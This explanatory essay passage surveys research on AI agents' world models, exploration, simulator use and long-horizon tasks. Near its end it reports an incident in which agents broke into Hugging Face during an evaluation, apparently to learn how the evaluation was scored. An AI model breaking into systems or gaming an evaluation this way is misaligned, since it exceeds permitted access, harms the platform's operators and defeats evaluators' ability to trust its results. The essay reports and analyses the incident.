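- In *change detection*, one of the rules changes while the agent is acting, and it has to identify when. It gets partial credit for answering too late and none for answering too early.
- In *planning*, it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

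Change detection is especially useful evidence on this question because an agent can notice that a rule has changed only if it expected a different outcome. A system that stored only which action to take in each situation would have no expected outcome to compare with the actual one.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored nearly perfectly on all three types of task and outscored every model. But the human baseline is very generous. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th-percentile score, arguing that low scores often reflected a lack of effort. On a task marked right or wrong, this gives humans full marks even if only five of the twenty succeed. Each model had a single attempt. ARC-AGI-3's baseline also leaves out people who failed, because it is the median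 among those who finished a level, but the two baselines are not comparable.

How people explored is more informative than their scores. About an eighth of their different actions were resets, and another eighth were decisions to do nothing for a turn. For each model, resets and doing nothing together made up less than 7%. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of what they had done before, like an experimenter changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Doing nothing is a useful experiment too, because an agent can't tell which changes its actions caused unless it knows what happens without them.

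The models also had trouble revising their beliefs. In the prediction task, they sometimes recognised that their observations contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still answered according to those rules. They seem to have had a world model and failed to correct it, rather than lacked one. Warrier and colleagues note that they haven't shown that poor exploration caused the low scores.

These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost perfect in about half a year, and the gap on AutumnBench may have closed too. But an agent that quickly learns a game's fixed rules might still be slow to notice when a rule changes.

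### Agents with a simulator at hand

LeCun's design gives an agent a world model to consult before it acts. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether existing agents would benefit from one. At each step, the agent chose an action and decided whether to carry it out or only simulate it. The tasks included playing Sokoban, navigating a house and moving objects with a robot arm. For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

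Most of the nine models did slightly worse with the simulator available. The exceptions were GPT-5 and its smaller version. Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. When agents did use it, they misused the predictions about 15% of the time. Larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly struggled with deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it.

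The set-up may have discouraged agents from using the simulator. As the researchers describe it, a simulated step uses up one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real step does. Each simulation also starts from the real current state, so an agent sees only one step ahead unless it submits several actions at once. In Sokoban, a bad push may not matter until many moves later. Agents that ignored the simulator could also have been making their own predictions, as the small Sokoban networks do in their activations. But the models in this study solved at most 6% of Sokoban levels without the simulator, so any predictions they made can't have been very good.

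The study shows that giving an agent an accurate world model isn't enough to make it plan. Language models that built a map from their prompt often failed to use it, and the agents in this study often failed to use a simulator outside the network.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, suspect that simulation gives an agent only some of the information it needs. Before changing lanes, for example, it is more important for a driver to know that the blind spot is unchecked than to predict how the change will go. The researchers therefore gave agents a record of what was known and unknown about the present. In a household game, a mug might be in any of five cupboards, so each starts with a 20% chance of containing it. If the agent opens one and finds no mug, the chance for each of the other four rises to 25%. Agents with this record did better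 in environments they could only partly see, and the benefit added to that of simulation.

The researchers wrote the record-keeping rules by hand for each game, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent could learn them. It does suggest that these agents, including one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, were not keeping an equally good record themselves, since a second record would otherwise have helped them little.

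### Keeping a world running

A harder test is to have the model maintain the simulated world itself. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a story in instalments and has it update a simulated world to match. Suppose a courier takes a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. Before the gate opens, the model must record that the courier handed over the card, even if the story doesn't mention it. Otherwise the final state can be correct, with the gate open, even though the guard never received the card.

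The researchers gave one score for whether the required events happened and another for whether they happened in the right relation to each other. Across eight models, the first score ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 and the second from 0.51 to 0.74. Performance on causal relations fell most as the task got harder. Models satisfied 68% of the causal requirements on average when the world came with its objects and rules in place, but only 36% when they had just a map and had to build the rest.

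In a second set of tasks, the models predicted how a simulated world would change. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of predicted changes that were right and R is the share of actual changes that the model predicted. If ten things change, and a model predicts eight changes and gets four right, then P is 0.5, R is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44. A prediction counts only if it gives the exact new value.

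When the models had the full rules, the better ones scored between 0.56 and 0.72. With only a qualitative description, every model scored 0.15 or below. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on the text of the rules and haven't mastered how the world works. That seems unfair, because someone who learns that a stove heats a pot, but not how fast, can't be expected to give the exact temperature. The models did much better at predicting which rules would take effect, scoring between 0.28 and 0.50.

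Without full rules or feedback, the models' average accuracy fell from 0.27 at the start of a run to 0.04 at the end. When they acted and saw the true result after each step, accuracy stayed close to 0.4. But when they had to predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead, no model reached 0.25. So the models could follow a changing world for a long time with regular corrections, but they predicted its distant future poorly.

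The researchers did not test the strongest models of late 2026, and they tested five of the eight models only on a subset of cases chosen to bring out differences. Unlike on ARC-AGI-3, running one of the models in a different harness made no significant difference.

### Long tasks at work

An agent that predicts only a little way ahead can still finish a very long task if it gets feedback along the way, so finishing one doesn't necessarily show that the agent can predict far ahead.

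METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a widely used measure of such success in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and run agents on the same tasks. They then fit a curve for the agent's chance of success,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time people need and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's *time horizon* is h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. With h at eight hours and β at 1, for example, an agent would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. In early 2025 METR put the best model's time horizon at just under an hour. Leading agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

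A time horizon measures how long the work would take a person, not how far ahead the agent plans. Eight hours of work may consist of fixing a hundred small faults one after another, which an agent could do without ever considering more than the next fault.

Some projects are much longer than METR's tasks. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. The code was for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind its own coding agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, directed most of that work.

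The calculation by Alaswad and colleagues, in which small errors per token ruin a long task, doesn't describe these projects. Agents that finish such work must be finding and correcting their mistakes. That requires them to respond to the consequences of their actions, though not necessarily to foresee them.

An agent rewriting a program also gets unusually good feedback. The old version shows what the new one should do, and the compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects many kinds of mistake. The agent could make a lot of progress by translating one piece, running it and fixing whatever failed.

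Foresight matters more for decisions whose consequences appear late. Early in a rewrite, somebody has to decide how the parts of the new program will share data, and a bad choice may cause no trouble until thousands of lines depend on it. If the agent made such choices well, it probably considered what they would lead to, but it may have copied a design that usually works, or the supervising engineer may have made the choices. We can't tell which from the finished program.

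The memory, tools and repeated prompting also belong to the system, not to the network alone. Van Duijn and colleagues include managing the agent's state and constructing its prompts among the harness's tasks. A network that would stop after one answer can work for days because the harness keeps calling it. We can't infer from this persistence whether the network represents a distant goal, because the goal may simply be a sentence that the harness includes in every prompt.

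Researchers could learn more by changing a requirement halfway through a project than by measuring the project's length. Forced detours exposed the weakness of networks trained on routes through Manhattan in a similar way. An agent that understood why it had made its earlier choices should revise the ones that depended on the old requirement and keep the rest.

Agents sometimes do things that nobody expected. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR found that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. LeCun read less into such behavior, telling Fortune on 1 October that such agents do exactly what they were asked to do.

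The two accounts can both be true. An agent asked to do well in an evaluation may break into a server because it expects to find information there that will help it do well. In that case, somebody gave the agent its goal, and the agent chose the break-in for its expected result. LeCun's reply is about where the goal came from, so it doesn't support the view that these agents only react. An agent following an instruction may still have to work out what will fulfil it.
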